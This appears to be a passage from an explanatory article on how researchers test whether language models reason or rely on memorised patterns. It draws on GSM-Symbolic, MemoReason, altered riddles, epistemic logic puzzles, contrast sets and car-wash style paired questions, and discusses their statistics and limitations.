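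In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with new names and numbers but the same solution steps. They also made versions with an extra clause irrelevant to the answer. The table shows accuracy in percent for six of the 25 models they tested.

| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | With an irrelevant clause |
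|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53.0 | 41.4 | 11.2 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 74.0 | 74.6 | 18.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0 | 79.1 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 77.4 |

When only the names changed, most models stayed close to their original scores. Changing the numbers lowered accuracy more. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested contamination as one explanation, but also drew the much broader conclusion that language models imitate reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically.

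The evidence for a general decline is weaker than it first looked. Mirzadeh and colleagues treated the original score as exact when they tested whether the 50 new scores differed from it. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, objected that the original score is uncertain. A model that gets 87% of such questions right in the long run would score between about 80% and 94% on most random sets of 100. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not statistically significant under the test that Ivanova and colleagues prefer, but defend their own assumptions.

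That test treats the original and new questions as unrelated samples, which is too cautious, because every new question shares a template with an original. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, used a method that takes the shared templates into account. They retested 20 of the open models and fitted

log-odds of a correct answer = baseline for the template + b × (1 for a new version, 0 for the original).

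A negative b means that the model does worse on new versions of the same problem. The change was statistically significant for eight of the 20 models, before any correction for the number of models tested. The other 12 may also have been affected, since with only 100 original questions per model, the test could easily miss a moderate effect.

Długosz and colleagues also found that the new versions contain larger numbers. At some threshold, the share of numbers below it was 12 percentage points lower in the new questions. To measure the load that numbers place on a model, they summed the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in each question. A problem with the numbers 30 and 4 scores 1.48 + 0.60 = 2.08, and one with 250 and 12 scores 3.48. Including this measure in the analysis made the remaining effect of the new versions non-significant for four of the eight models.

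Mirzadeh and colleagues had argued that arithmetic was not the problem, because two of the models could add numbers of up to four digits almost perfectly. But the word problems also require multiplication and division. For Phi-2, the decline disappeared when the model wrote a short program and a computer did the calculation, which suggests that arithmetic was the cause. For Gemma 2 9B and the mathematics model Mathstral, Długosz and colleagues found no explanation other than patterns learned in training. All 20 models were small and are now old, so these results provide little evidence about current ones.

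Adding the irrelevant clause lowered accuracy far more than changing names and numbers did. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are rather small. The correct total is 190, but o1-mini and a Llama 3 model subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. This looks like a misapplied strategy of using every number, since ordinary school problems rarely include one that the solution doesn't need.

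However, some of these questions are odd. One is how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" a few of each. A reader could reasonably think the donation is meant to matter. Mirzadeh and colleagues did not test how people would answer.

Later models seem less sensitive to changes in wording. *TEMPER* (2026) compared ordinary problems with emotionally reworded versions. On GSM8K, 13 of 14 open models did significantly worse on the emotional versions. GPT-4o, o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 lost only 1 to 3%, which was not significant with 200 to 400 questions. A two-point drop on 300 questions is six questions, so the loss could be real but too small for this test to detect.

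### Real and invented documents

Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026), in *MemoReason*, made similar changes to whole passages. They collected 100 passages on well-known subjects such as the Apollo programme, mostly from Wikipedia, and prepared 12 questions about each. They generated ten versions of every passage with invented names, numbers and dates. Rules kept each version coherent. For example, if a passage reported 14 casualties, 9 injured and 5 dead, the new figures also had to add up.

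The questions involve arithmetic, dates, other kinds of inference, or finding a stated fact. For each type, a passage has one question whose answer changes in the invented versions, one whose answer stays the same, and one that the passage doesn't answer. The researchers tested nine models, and the table shows how accuracy changed between the real and invented passages.

| Questions | Range across models (points) | Average (points) | Models with a significant fall |
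|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, answer changes | −8.1 to −6.5 | −7.2 | 9 of 9 |
| Finding a stated fact, answer changes | −9.3 to −1.9 | −5.5 | 6 of 9 |
| Reasoning, answer stays the same | −6.0 to +1.5 | −2.1 | 3 of 9 |

The drop in scores on reasoning questions whose answers change is consistent, but the models also lost an average of 5.5 points when they only had to find a fact in the passage. GPT-OSS 120B, an open OpenAI model, lost 8.0 points on reasoning and 7.8 on finding facts. Much of the familiarity effect may therefore arise when models read and copy unfamiliar details, before any reasoning starts.

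The smaller loss on reasoning questions whose answers stay the same is harder to interpret. If unfamiliar material only made reasoning harder, performance on these questions should have fallen about as much as on the others. Memory may still help with them because the old answer remains correct, or they may depend less than the other questions on the details that changed.

The effect matters even for strong models. On reasoning questions whose answers changed, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most accurate of the nine, scored 7.8 points lower with the invented passages than with the real ones. It got 325 of 3,000 wrong, so its error rate rose from about 3% to about 11%. Its overall score fell less, from 95.7% to 92.3%, but that total includes questions whose answers stayed the same and questions that the passage didn't answer. The newest models in this and the following experiments date from the first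 half of 2026, so the loss may be smaller in current ones.

More reasoning did not remove the gap in the models that Tighidet and colleagues tested. They ran GPT-OSS 20B at three settings for how long it reasons before answering.

| Reasoning effort | Real passages | Invented passages | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90.75% | 87.65% | 3.10 |
| Medium | 94.25% | 89.90% | 4.35 |
| High | 92.67% | 88.31% | 4.36 |

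Medium effort was best on both kinds of passage, and the gap between the two kinds did not differ significantly across the three effort levels. Tighidet and colleagues also compared two versions of the open model OLMo 3, one of which reasons at length. On reasoning questions, that version scored 15.0 points higher than the other on the real passages and 12.6 points higher on the invented ones, so reasoning at length helped slightly more with familiar material.

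In another experiment, the researchers replaced only some of the details in each passage with invented ones. Accuracy was usually lowest when 50% to 80% of the details were invented, rather than when all of them were. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, scored 91.9% with 80% of the details replaced and 92.3% with all of them replaced. Tighidet and colleagues suggest that mixing real and invented details creates conflicts with what the model learned in training. For instance, a passage might put a real astronaut on an invented mission in the wrong year.

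This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for the dip is weak. In six of the seven models tested this way, accuracy recovered by only 0.4 to 0.9 points, and the researchers did not show that the recovery was significant. Chance alone will also usually make the lowest of several noisy scores lower than the last one.

People also reason better about familiar things, so one could argue that the models' losses on unfamiliar subjects are unremarkable. In the best-known example, the Wason selection task, people choose which cards to turn over to check whether a rule holds. Far more people choose correctly when the rule is about the legal drinking age than when it is about letters and numbers. This comparison is a good answer to the claim that familiarity effects prove models don't reason at all. It doesn't help someone who wants to use a score on famous subjects to predict performance on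 a company's private documents, because the model would do worse on those documents whether or not people would too. Tighidet and colleagues did not test people on their passages, so we don't know how much familiarity would affect human performance on them.

The invented passages could also be harder for reasons other than unfamiliarity. Replacing dozens of details by rule can make a passage slightly inconsistent, and an invented name may be harder to copy correctly than a common one. The researchers checked the templates by hand to reduce this risk. One audit found problems in about 1.4% of the questions, and the researchers corrected them. Errors at that rate could not explain a loss of 7 points, though less obvious oddities might contribute.

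### Whether the models were recalling answers

*MemoReason* also tests recall directly. If a model skips the reasoning and answers from memory, its wrong answers about an invented passage should match the right answers about the real one. On reasoning questions, such matches made up only 1.0% to 3.2% of each model's failures.

This rules out recall in which memory overrides the passage, but not a weaker form in which the model uses memory only when it has trouble with the passage. Memory would then help it answer questions about real passages. In an invented passage, the unfamiliar names would not trigger any recall, so the model's mistakes would not match the old answers. The weaker form would also help explain why models' performance dropped less on questions whose answers stayed the same.

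Tighidet and colleagues partly addressed this possibility in a second test, which kept the real names and changed only the numbers and dates, so the names could still trigger the old facts. The old answer still made up only 2.0% to 3.2% of failures in the four models they tested. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made 307 mistakes on reasoning questions in this test, compared with 325 when the names were invented too. This suggests that invented names account for little of its loss of accuracy, and that changed numbers and dates matter more. Conflict between the familiar names and the new figures may also have caused some of the 307 mistakes.

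If exposure in training were the cause, losses should also be larger on passages whose names were more common in the training text. Tighidet and colleagues could check this for OLMo 3 because its training data are public. They found no clear relationship between how often a passage's names occurred and how much accuracy fell when the names were replaced (a correlation of −0.10, with a margin of error that includes zero). This contrasts with the large frequency effects that Razeghi and colleagues found, but all 100 passages were about well-known subjects. The test therefore compared common names with very common ones, which may not differ much in their effect.

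Another way to test for recall is to delete information that the solver needs. *Load-Bearing Context* (Majmudar and Filatova, 2026) does this with 53 puzzles from the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad. Each puzzle gives sentences in an unfamiliar language with English translations, and the solver must work out the rules and translate new sentences. In a puzzle about Pali, an ancient Indian language, only one example contains the word *hoti* ("is"), and two questions require it. Without that example, a solver who relies only on the puzzle should say that these two questions cannot be answered.

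The three models tested seldom did so, although they were instructed to. On 21 of the 53 puzzles, Gemini 3 Flash did at least as well after a deletion that, by its own judgment, made the original answers impossible to derive. On a Cherokee puzzle, its score rose from 70% to 90%.

The models may have recalled the answers, since the puzzles and their answers are public, but these results don't demonstrate it. In 14 of the 21 cases the score stayed the same, which is unsurprising when a deletion affects only one or two questions out of many. A model may also infer a missing word from related words that remain. The improvements in the other seven cases can't come from losing information, and random variation between single runs may explain some of them. Majmudar and Filatova acknowledge that their method can't distinguish recall from inference.

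### Riddles without the trick

Famous riddles are a better test of misapplied strategies, because a small edit can make the usual method wrong. In one riddle, two fathers and two sons catch three fish and have one each. The solution is that they are three people: a grandfather, his son and his grandson. If they catch four fish instead, there is no puzzle, because two fathers and two sons can be four people.

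In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) collected 30 riddles and edited each one to remove the trick. They asked nine models each question ten times and gave 100 people six questions each. The models averaged 84.9% on the real riddles and 50.7% on the edited versions. People, by contrast, averaged 50.5% on the real riddles and 80.5% on the edited versions.

To check for memorisation, the researchers gave each model the first 40% of every real riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The table shows the share of riddles each model reproduced almost exactly, and its accuracy.

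| | Riddles reproduced | Accuracy on real riddles | Accuracy without the trick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 94.3% | 47.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 30% | 78.0% | 39.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 27% | 89.3% | 46.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 74.8% | 57.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 73.4% | 50.4% |
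| Qwen3.5 397B | 3% | 73.5% | 50.7% |

The models that could reproduce more riddles were also more accurate on the real ones. For individual riddles, when a model's continuation was one standard deviation closer to the original, its odds of solving the real riddle were 43% higher, but its odds of answering the altered version correctly were 24% lower. If a riddle were just easier to understand, models should do better on both versions, so this is good evidence that memory was involved.

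Memorisation doesn't make the failure inevitable, however. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced the same share of riddles, but on versions without the trick, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 34.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 86.0%. Gemini 3.1 Pro had evidently memorised the riddles but still accounted for the edits in most cases.

Fascendini and colleagues interpret the failures as a misapplied strategy of looking for a trick in anything that resembles a riddle. As evidence, they report that 90.8% of the models' mistakes on the altered versions used "inventive" reasoning where a literal answer was enough. But that category combines two mechanisms. Explaining the four fish with a grandfather, a father and a son is recall of the old answer, while making up a new trick is a misapplied strategy. Counting how often the wrong answers match the original solutions, as Tighidet and colleagues did, would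 separate the two.

The comparison with people is also uneven. None of the models used extended reasoning, and the prompt asked for one definitive answer and a one-sentence explanation, while people had as much time as they wanted. A model that works through the question before answering has more opportunity to take into account that there are four fish. Reasoning clearly helped GPT-5.5 on CLadder, so the riddle results may not hold for models with reasoning on. The researchers also excluded answers from people who already knew a riddle, but most of the riddles were probably in the models' training data. The models' lead on real riddles may therefore reflect familiarity more than skill.

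Some of the altered questions are also strange. "How is that possible?" normally implies that something needs explaining, and one question asks what is *not* full of holes and can still hold water. A reader may look for a trick because the question seems pointless without one. Fascendini and colleagues partly allowed for this by accepting inventive answers that resolved the question logically. People also scored 80.5%, which shows that most of the altered questions were clear enough to answer.

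### Logic puzzles in new stories

In the muddy children puzzle, several children can see each other's foreheads but not their own. Their father announces that at least one child is muddy, then repeatedly asks whether they know if they are muddy. Suppose two are muddy. Each of them sees one muddy child and can't answer in the first round. If only one child were muddy, that child would have seen no mud and answered at once. Since nobody did, both muddy children can infer that they are muddy and answer in the second round.

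The same reasoning gives a general formula. If k children are muddy and the father announces that at least q are, the muddy children first know in round

k − q + 1,

and the clean children one round later. A model that has learned this formula can solve any standard version of the puzzle without working out what each child knows.

In *Beyond Memorization*, Gabay, Stanovsky and Peterfreund (2026) varied the story and the logic of puzzles separately. They used three well-known stories, including the muddy children, and wrote four new ones, such as one about gymnasts who know which of the others have reached an Olympic final. In the standard puzzles everyone can see everyone else, but in the harder ones each person sees only a random selection of the others, so the formula for the standard puzzles no longer applies.

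The table gives macro-F1 scores, which average a model's performance on puzzles whose answer is "yes" and puzzles whose answer is "no". A perfect score is 1. A model that always answered "yes" would score about 0.38 on the harder puzzles.

| Model | Standard, known story | Standard, new story | Partial view, known story | Partial view, new story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B Thinking | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
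| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.56 |

In the standard puzzles, changing the story made almost no difference to three of the models and little to GPT-5 nano. This suggests that the models were not recalling particular answers, and that unfamiliar stories do not always make reasoning harder. The models either had learned the formula in a way that carries over to new stories or could work out the answer each time.

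All four models did much worse when each person saw only some of the others. Gabay and colleagues take this as a sign that the models rely on recognising familiar puzzles and have limited ability to track what others know. This is a reasonable interpretation, but the harder puzzles also require much more work, so a solver who understood the method could still make a mistake. With ten people and an announcement that at least eight have the property, for example, the solver has to work out which of 56 possible combinations each round of answers rules out, given what each person can see.

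GPT-5 did better on the harder puzzles when the story was new than when it was well known. The logic was identical, so difficulty can't explain the difference. This is the best evidence of a misapplied strategy, because the well-known stories may have prompted GPT-5 to use the standard solution where it didn't apply. GPT-5 nano showed the reverse pattern, so the effect of a familiar story depends on the model.

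These results cover only models that could already solve the standard puzzles. Gabay and colleagues left out five others, including Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 46% on the ordinary muddy children puzzle, where guessing between "yes" and "no" would give 50%. The prompt required the answer before the explanation, so a model that wasn't reasoning beforehand had to answer before working anything out. Claude Opus 4.6's low score may reflect this format more than its ability to solve the puzzle.

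The wrong answers on the harder puzzles could show more directly whether the models were misapplying the standard solution. If they were, their wrong answers should often match what the formula gives when everyone can see everyone else. If they were instead using the right method but making mistakes as they worked through the combinations, their wrong answers should vary more and become more common as the number of combinations grows.

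## Matched questions that test whether the answer changes when it should

In February 2026, a question spread on social media about whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. All four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking. In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich put the question to 53 models for the software company Opper. Eleven answered "drive" on a single try. Over ten tries, only five answered "drive" every time, and 33 never did.

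The wrong answers follow a shortcut that usually works, walking when the distance is short. The right answers are harder to interpret, because a model that always recommends driving gives the same answer as one that takes the car into account. Perplexity's Sonar chose "drive" on the single try, and its explanation was that walking burns calories and producing the extra food pollutes more than driving 50 metres. When Wunderlich repeated the question ten times, Sonar produced the same argument but chose "walk" every time.

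Adding more questions doesn't solve this problem if the same kind of answer is always right. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) scored models on 100 brainteasers, including one about whether to walk or sail to a repair dock with a boat that needs repairs. None of the brainteasers has a counterpart in which walking would be right. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,145 requests that each contain something impossible, such as refuelling a battery-electric car at a petrol station. The correct response is always to object, and the best of 12 models did so 54.8% of the time. A model could score 100% on this test and still object to ordinary requests, because the test contains none. When the reason for an answer is always present, a test can't show whether the model responded to that reason or generally prefers that kind of answer.

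### Edited reviews and contrast sets

One remedy is to ask each question again with a small edit that changes the correct answer. For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019), Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton paid online workers to rewrite about 2,400 film reviews so that praise became criticism or the reverse. The workers had to keep each review coherent and change nothing else. One rewrite changed "worst ever" to "wildest ever" in the description of a scene and raised the rating from 3 stars out of 10 to 8.

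A simple classifier trained on word counts from the original reviews scored 80.0% on other originals and 51.0% on the edited ones, about the same as guessing. It had given weight to words like "horror" and "romantic", which the workers left alone because they don't express an opinion. BERT's score fell much less, from 87.4% to 82.2%. (Kaushik and colleagues also added the edited reviews to the training set to balance it.)

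They edited sentence pairs from SNLI too. For each pair, workers wrote two new premises, so that the same hypothesis took each of the other two labels. A model that sees only the hypothesis must give all three versions the same answer. If it is right about the original, it is wrong about both edits, and if it is wrong about the original, it is right about one of the two. A hypothesis-only classifier that scored 69.0% on the originals should therefore score

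(100 − 69.0) / 2 = 15.5%

on the edits, and it scored 15.4%. BERT, which saw both sentences, fell from 90.4% to 54.3%. If it had ignored the premises it would have scored about 5%, so it used them, but not reliably.

*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) turned this kind of editing into a general method for test sets. A contrast set is a test question together with slightly edited versions of it, most of which have a different answer. Gardner and colleagues recommend that the creators of a data set write the edits themselves, without looking at any model's answers, so that the edits don't target one model's quirks. They score a model by its consistency, the share of contrast sets in which it answers every version correctly. On pairs with opposite answers, a model that never changes its answer has an accuracy of 50% but a consistency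 of 0%, while a model that guesses at random has an average accuracy of 50% and an average consistency of 25%.

The researchers made contrast sets for ten data sets. On film reviews, BERT scored 93.8% on the original test and 84.2% on the edited versions. It got both versions right for 77.8% of reviews, which is about the lowest share possible given the two accuracies (93.8 + 84.2 − 100 = 78.0). If both accuracies cover the same reviews, BERT almost never got both versions wrong, and nearly all its errors came from giving the two versions the same answer.

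A parser, a program that works out the grammar of a sentence, was among the lowest scorers. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the last phrase goes with "talks", but in "They demanded talks with great urgency" it goes with "demanded". The parser got both versions right in 17.3% of pairs, fewer than random guessing would, so it mostly attached the phrase to the same word regardless of the phrase's meaning.

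Edited questions might simply be harder, so the researchers tested themselves on four of the data sets. Their scores fell by 0.4 to 6.8 points, and the model's score fell further on each. But on Quoref, a reading test, the researchers lost 6.8 points and the model lost 15.1, so difficulty may explain nearly half of the model's loss. Later, *The Riddle Riddle* used paired riddles with and without a trick, and *MemoReason* used paired real and invented passages.

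### Selectivity

*The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies paired testing to questions like the one about the car wash. Each question offers two actions, one that respects an unstated constraint (drive, because the car must be there) and one that an obvious cue favours (walk, because the car wash is close). The constraint applies in the "active" version, while an edit makes it irrelevant in the "removed" version, for example by sending the person to the car wash to buy a gift card.

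Let pA be the probability that the model chooses the constrained action in the active version, and pR the probability that it chooses the same action in the removed version. Selectivity is the difference:

S = pA − pR.

In the removed version the constrained action is wrong, so the model is right with probability 1 − pR. Its paired accuracy is the average over the two versions:

(pA + 1 − pR) / 2 = (1 + S) / 2.

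A one-sided test reports only pA. It therefore overstates paired accuracy by

pA − (1 + pA − pR) / 2 = [pR − (1 − pA)] / 2.

Here pR is how often the model applies a constraint that is absent, and 1 − pA is how often it misses one that is present. The one-sided score is too high whenever pR is greater than 1 − pA.

| Model | pA | pR | Selectivity | Paired accuracy | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
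| Always drives | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 50% | 50 points |
| Always walks | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% | −50 points |
| Tosses a coin | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| Always takes the car into account | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 100% | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 91% | 9 points |

The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 come from 100 pairs that Li and colleagues wrote. Its average of 0.82 reflects reliable answers on most pairs and complete failure on the rest, rather than slight uncertainty about every pair. Its usual answer changed correctly in 81 pairs, and in the other 19 it usually chose the constrained action for both questions.

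### How the answer changes with distance

Language models assign a probability to each possible next word, and with open models researchers can read these probabilities directly. Li and colleagues used them to calculate

s = log p(walk) − log p(drive),

which is positive when the model favours walking. They did this for seven open models, with the car wash at 14 distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. For comparison, they also asked about a coffee shop at the same distances, where walking makes sense if the shop is near.

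If the constraint settled the matter, s would be below zero for the car wash at every distance. If it were only one influence among several, the car wash curve would look like the coffee shop curve moved down by some amount δ:

s(car wash, d) ≈ s(coffee shop, d) + δ.

The results mostly fit the second equation. In all seven models, the preference for walking to the car wash weakened with distance much as the preference for walking to the coffee shop did, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.97. The table shows four of the models.

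| Model | s for coffee shop at 10 m | s for car wash at 10 m | Average shift | Shortest tested distance at which it favours driving to the car wash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | −10.1 | 1 km |
| Qwen3-8B | +13.8 | +5.0 | −4.9 | 200 m |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | −2.0 | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | −2.5 | 10 m |

The constraint had its largest effect on Qwen3-4B, but that model still favoured walking because its initial preference for walking was so strong. The constraint shifted the two GPT-OSS models by similar amounts, but only the larger one favoured driving to a nearby car wash, because its initial preference for walking was weak. A test with only the car wash question would have suggested that the constraint affected the larger model but not the smaller one.

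Li and colleagues conclude that the constraint shifts the decision without controlling it, even in GPT-OSS-120B, but the evidence for that model is mixed. At 10 metres it correctly favoured walking to the coffee shop and driving to the car wash, and its car wash score stayed below zero at every distance. The score kept falling as the distance grew, but this is not in itself a fault, since a car wash 50 kilometres away gives a second reason to drive. A question about replacing a flat tyre provides better evidence against the model, because the average shift was only −0.5 and the model favoured walking to a tyre shop 10 metres away.

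A high correlation also doesn't show that the shift is constant. For Qwen3-8B, the gap between the two curves was 8.8 at 10 metres but averaged 4.9, so the constraint flattened this model's curve somewhat.

The method requires the model to answer before writing any reasoning, which may change the result. In this experiment, GPT-OSS-120B favoured driving for all six phrasings of the car wash question. When Wunderlich asked it for a choice with an explanation, it answered "drive" in one of ten tries.

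### A broader test with loose pairs

To see how common the failure is, Li and colleagues wrote the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB), a set of 500 questions that includes 142 with a hidden constraint and 141 rewrites without one. They asked each of 14 models every question ten times. The table gives average accuracy on the questions with a constraint.

| Type of constraint | Example | Accuracy |
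|---|---|---|
| Something must be at the destination | The car at the car wash | 61.5% |
| The chosen means can't do the job | Carrying a sofa on foot | 91.0% |
| A precondition fails | Driving on a flat tyre | 93.3% |
| The place doesn't offer the service | Tyre repair at a petrol station | 83.9% |
| A step or time window is missed | The shop is closed | 81.7% |

The failure therefore occurs mainly in questions like the original one. Accuracy also depends on the strength of the cue. For 19 scenarios that the researchers wrote in three versions, average accuracy rose from 70.0% with a strong cue, such as a very short distance, to 84.3% with a weak one.

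Accuracy on the rewrites without a constraint averaged 73.9%, which suggests that models often choose the constrained action when they have no reason to. But the rewrites changed too much besides the constraint. Their length differed from that of the originals by about ten words on average. One original mentions a road trip the next day, and its rewrite mentions a friend's birthday.

Averaging HOB's two scores would put GPT-OSS-120B (about 79%) ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 (76%), but Claude Opus 4.6 leads by nine points on closely matched pairs. The newer questions also had a different format and grading method, so the looser pairs may not be the only reason the ranking reversed.

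Grading is a particular problem for paired tests. In a separate check, Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade answers whose correctness they already knew. When the grading instructions described the constraint from the active version, GPT-5.4 marked 95 of 96 correct answers to versions with the constraint removed as wrong. When the instructions contained only the question, the correct answer and the response, it made no errors in 480 cases. HOB's instructions stated when the constraint no longer applied, so its grades are probably much more accurate than those GPT-5.4 gave with the first set of instructions. Still, human graders agreed with HOB's grades less often on the rewrites (75% to 87%) than on other questions (89% to 97%).

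### CORE-100

For their main experiment, Li and colleagues built CORE-100, a set of 100 scenarios whose active and removed versions differ by a small edit, typically one or two words. In one, "couch" becomes "lamp", which a person can easily carry. They drafted 141 candidates with Claude and paid 22 trained people to check them. Five raters judged each version, and no rater saw two versions of the same scenario in one round. A scenario passed only if, for each version, at least four of the five raters preferred the expected action, and two other checkers agreed that only the intended fact had changed.

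Ten models then answered each question seven times, choosing between two labelled options. The researchers had registered their main analysis in advance. The table shows the raters and seven of the models.

| | pA | pR | Selectivity | Paired accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 93.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.84 | 92.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 91.3% |
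| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 90.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 81.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 80.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 70.5% |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 | 93.3% |

All ten models applied a constraint that was absent more often than they missed one that was present, so their one-sided scores were 4.3 to 11.1 points too high. Every difference remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

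The ranking also changed. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from first to fourth, DeepSeek R1 rose from fifth to second, and GPT-5.4 fell from seventh to ninth. These changes are less certain than the overstatement. The 95% confidence intervals for selectivity overlap for Claude Opus 4.6 (0.74 to 0.89) and DeepSeek R1 (0.78 to 0.90), so chance could account for their order.

As in HOB, the models mainly missed constraints that required something to be at the destination. They chose the constrained action in 73% of the active questions of this type, compared with 92% or more for every other type. GPT-5.4 did so in only 47%, and these 16 scenarios account for nearly all its misses. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro missed none of the 16. The models were similarly likely to apply absent constraints of every type.

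Nine of the ten models were less selective than the raters, but the human figure is inflated because the same ratings were used to choose the scenarios. At least four of five raters had to agree on each version, so their pA could not be below 0.8 or their pR above 0.2, which guaranteed a selectivity of at least 0.6. A fair comparison would need raters who had no part in choosing the scenarios, and they might well do worse. When Wunderlich had 10,000 people answer the original car wash question, 71.5% said "drive".

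### Prompts that seemed to cure the failure

Several researchers had reported that better instructions fix the car wash failure. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the question 20 times under each of six prompts. With no instructions, the model never answered "drive". It answered "drive" in 30% of tries when the prompt described the user and the parked car, and in 85% when the prompt made it set out the situation, task, action and result in turn. Combining both prompts with further background information raised the rate to 100%.

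Jo suggests that the four-step method works because the model has to state the task before it answers. In all 17 successes the stated task was about getting the car to the car wash, while in the three failures it was about the person. This is some evidence that the method brought out the constraint instead of merely making "drive" more likely, but Jo never asked a question to which "walk" was the right answer.

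The four steps were also much less reliable inside a long prompt. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) reports that the same short prompt worked in 100 of 100 tries with the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6. Inside a long prompt from an interview-coaching product, the steps worked in none of 20 tries with one user profile and six of 20 with another. In a separate trial, the model began its response with "walk" and then worked out that the car had to be there. Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which may make the model answer before it reasons. The long prompt differed in many other ways, so the experiment doesn't establish that these instructions were the cause.

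Wu and colleagues likewise found that telling two models to check whether a request was feasible made them object to impossible requests more often. The models might have become just as likely to object to possible requests, which a test that includes only impossible requests can't detect.

Li and colleagues tested three prompts with each of four models on both versions of the CORE-100 questions. The prompts asked the model to think step by step, to list the conditions necessary for the goal, or to break the goal into steps. Only one of the 12 combinations significantly improved selectivity. Asking DeepSeek R1 to break the goal into steps raised its selectivity by 0.04.

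Listing conditions left GPT-5.4's pA almost unchanged (+0.004) and raised its pR by 0.049. Li and colleagues say pA didn't improve because the model was already near its ceiling. But it was still missing about half the constraints of the car wash type, so the prompt could have helped with those questions but didn't.

A fourth prompt asked models to imagine that the most obvious resource or place was unavailable. DeepSeek R1's pR rose by 0.31 and its selectivity fell from 0.84 to 0.53, but its pA barely changed, so a test that measured only pA would have missed the harm.

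With the prompt that asks for a list of conditions, the share of all HOB questions that GPT-5.4 answered correctly in all ten tries rose from 65.8% to 74.8%, and Llama 4 Scout's share rose from 51.2% to 57.8%. But Llama's gain came entirely from questions without a constraint. On questions with a constraint, which the prompt was supposed to help with, its score fell from 66.9% to 57.0%.

GPT-5.4, however, improved by more than ten points both with and without a constraint, so one-sided scoring can't explain why its gain disappeared on CORE-100. The answer format may be part of the reason, because CORE-100 requires the choice on the first line of the response, and a model that doesn't reason beforehand has to choose before it lists any conditions. Jo's second study suggests that this order can cancel the benefit of such a prompt. The CORE-100 results are good evidence against these prompts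 in that format, but they don't show whether the prompts help when the model can reason first. None of these studies tested Jo's four-step prompt on matched pairs.

### What a pair leaves uncontrolled

A small edit can make a question odd or ambiguous. Raters found the removed versions in CORE-100 less natural than the active ones, with average scores of 3.3 to 3.6 out of 5 across the three rounds, compared with 4.0 to 4.2. They also chose the constrained action in 10% of removed versions, though they missed only 4% of the active constraints. The two DeepSeek models chose it in 12% of removed versions, so some of their errors there may come from unclear questions. Unclear questions can't be the main explanation for Llama 4 Scout's rate of 39%.

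Editing can also leave traces in the text. BERT could tell Kaushik and colleagues' edited film reviews from the originals 77.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A model's score on edited text may therefore fall partly because the text is unusual.

Selectivity weights both errors equally, although their consequences differ. Someone who walks to the car wash without the car can't wash it, while someone who drives 50 metres for a gift card still gets the card. Excessive caution can cause problems in other settings, so the right weights depend on how people will use the model. Reporting pA and pR separately lets readers choose their own weights.

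The forced choice between two options makes scoring easy but excludes some useful answers, such as asking whether the car is already at the car wash or explaining that the answer depends on the circumstances. Li and colleagues also dropped scenarios whose constraints were debatable, such as whether a jeweller would replace a watch battery. Questions like that are common in everyday advice, and the best answer is often to suggest phoning to ask.

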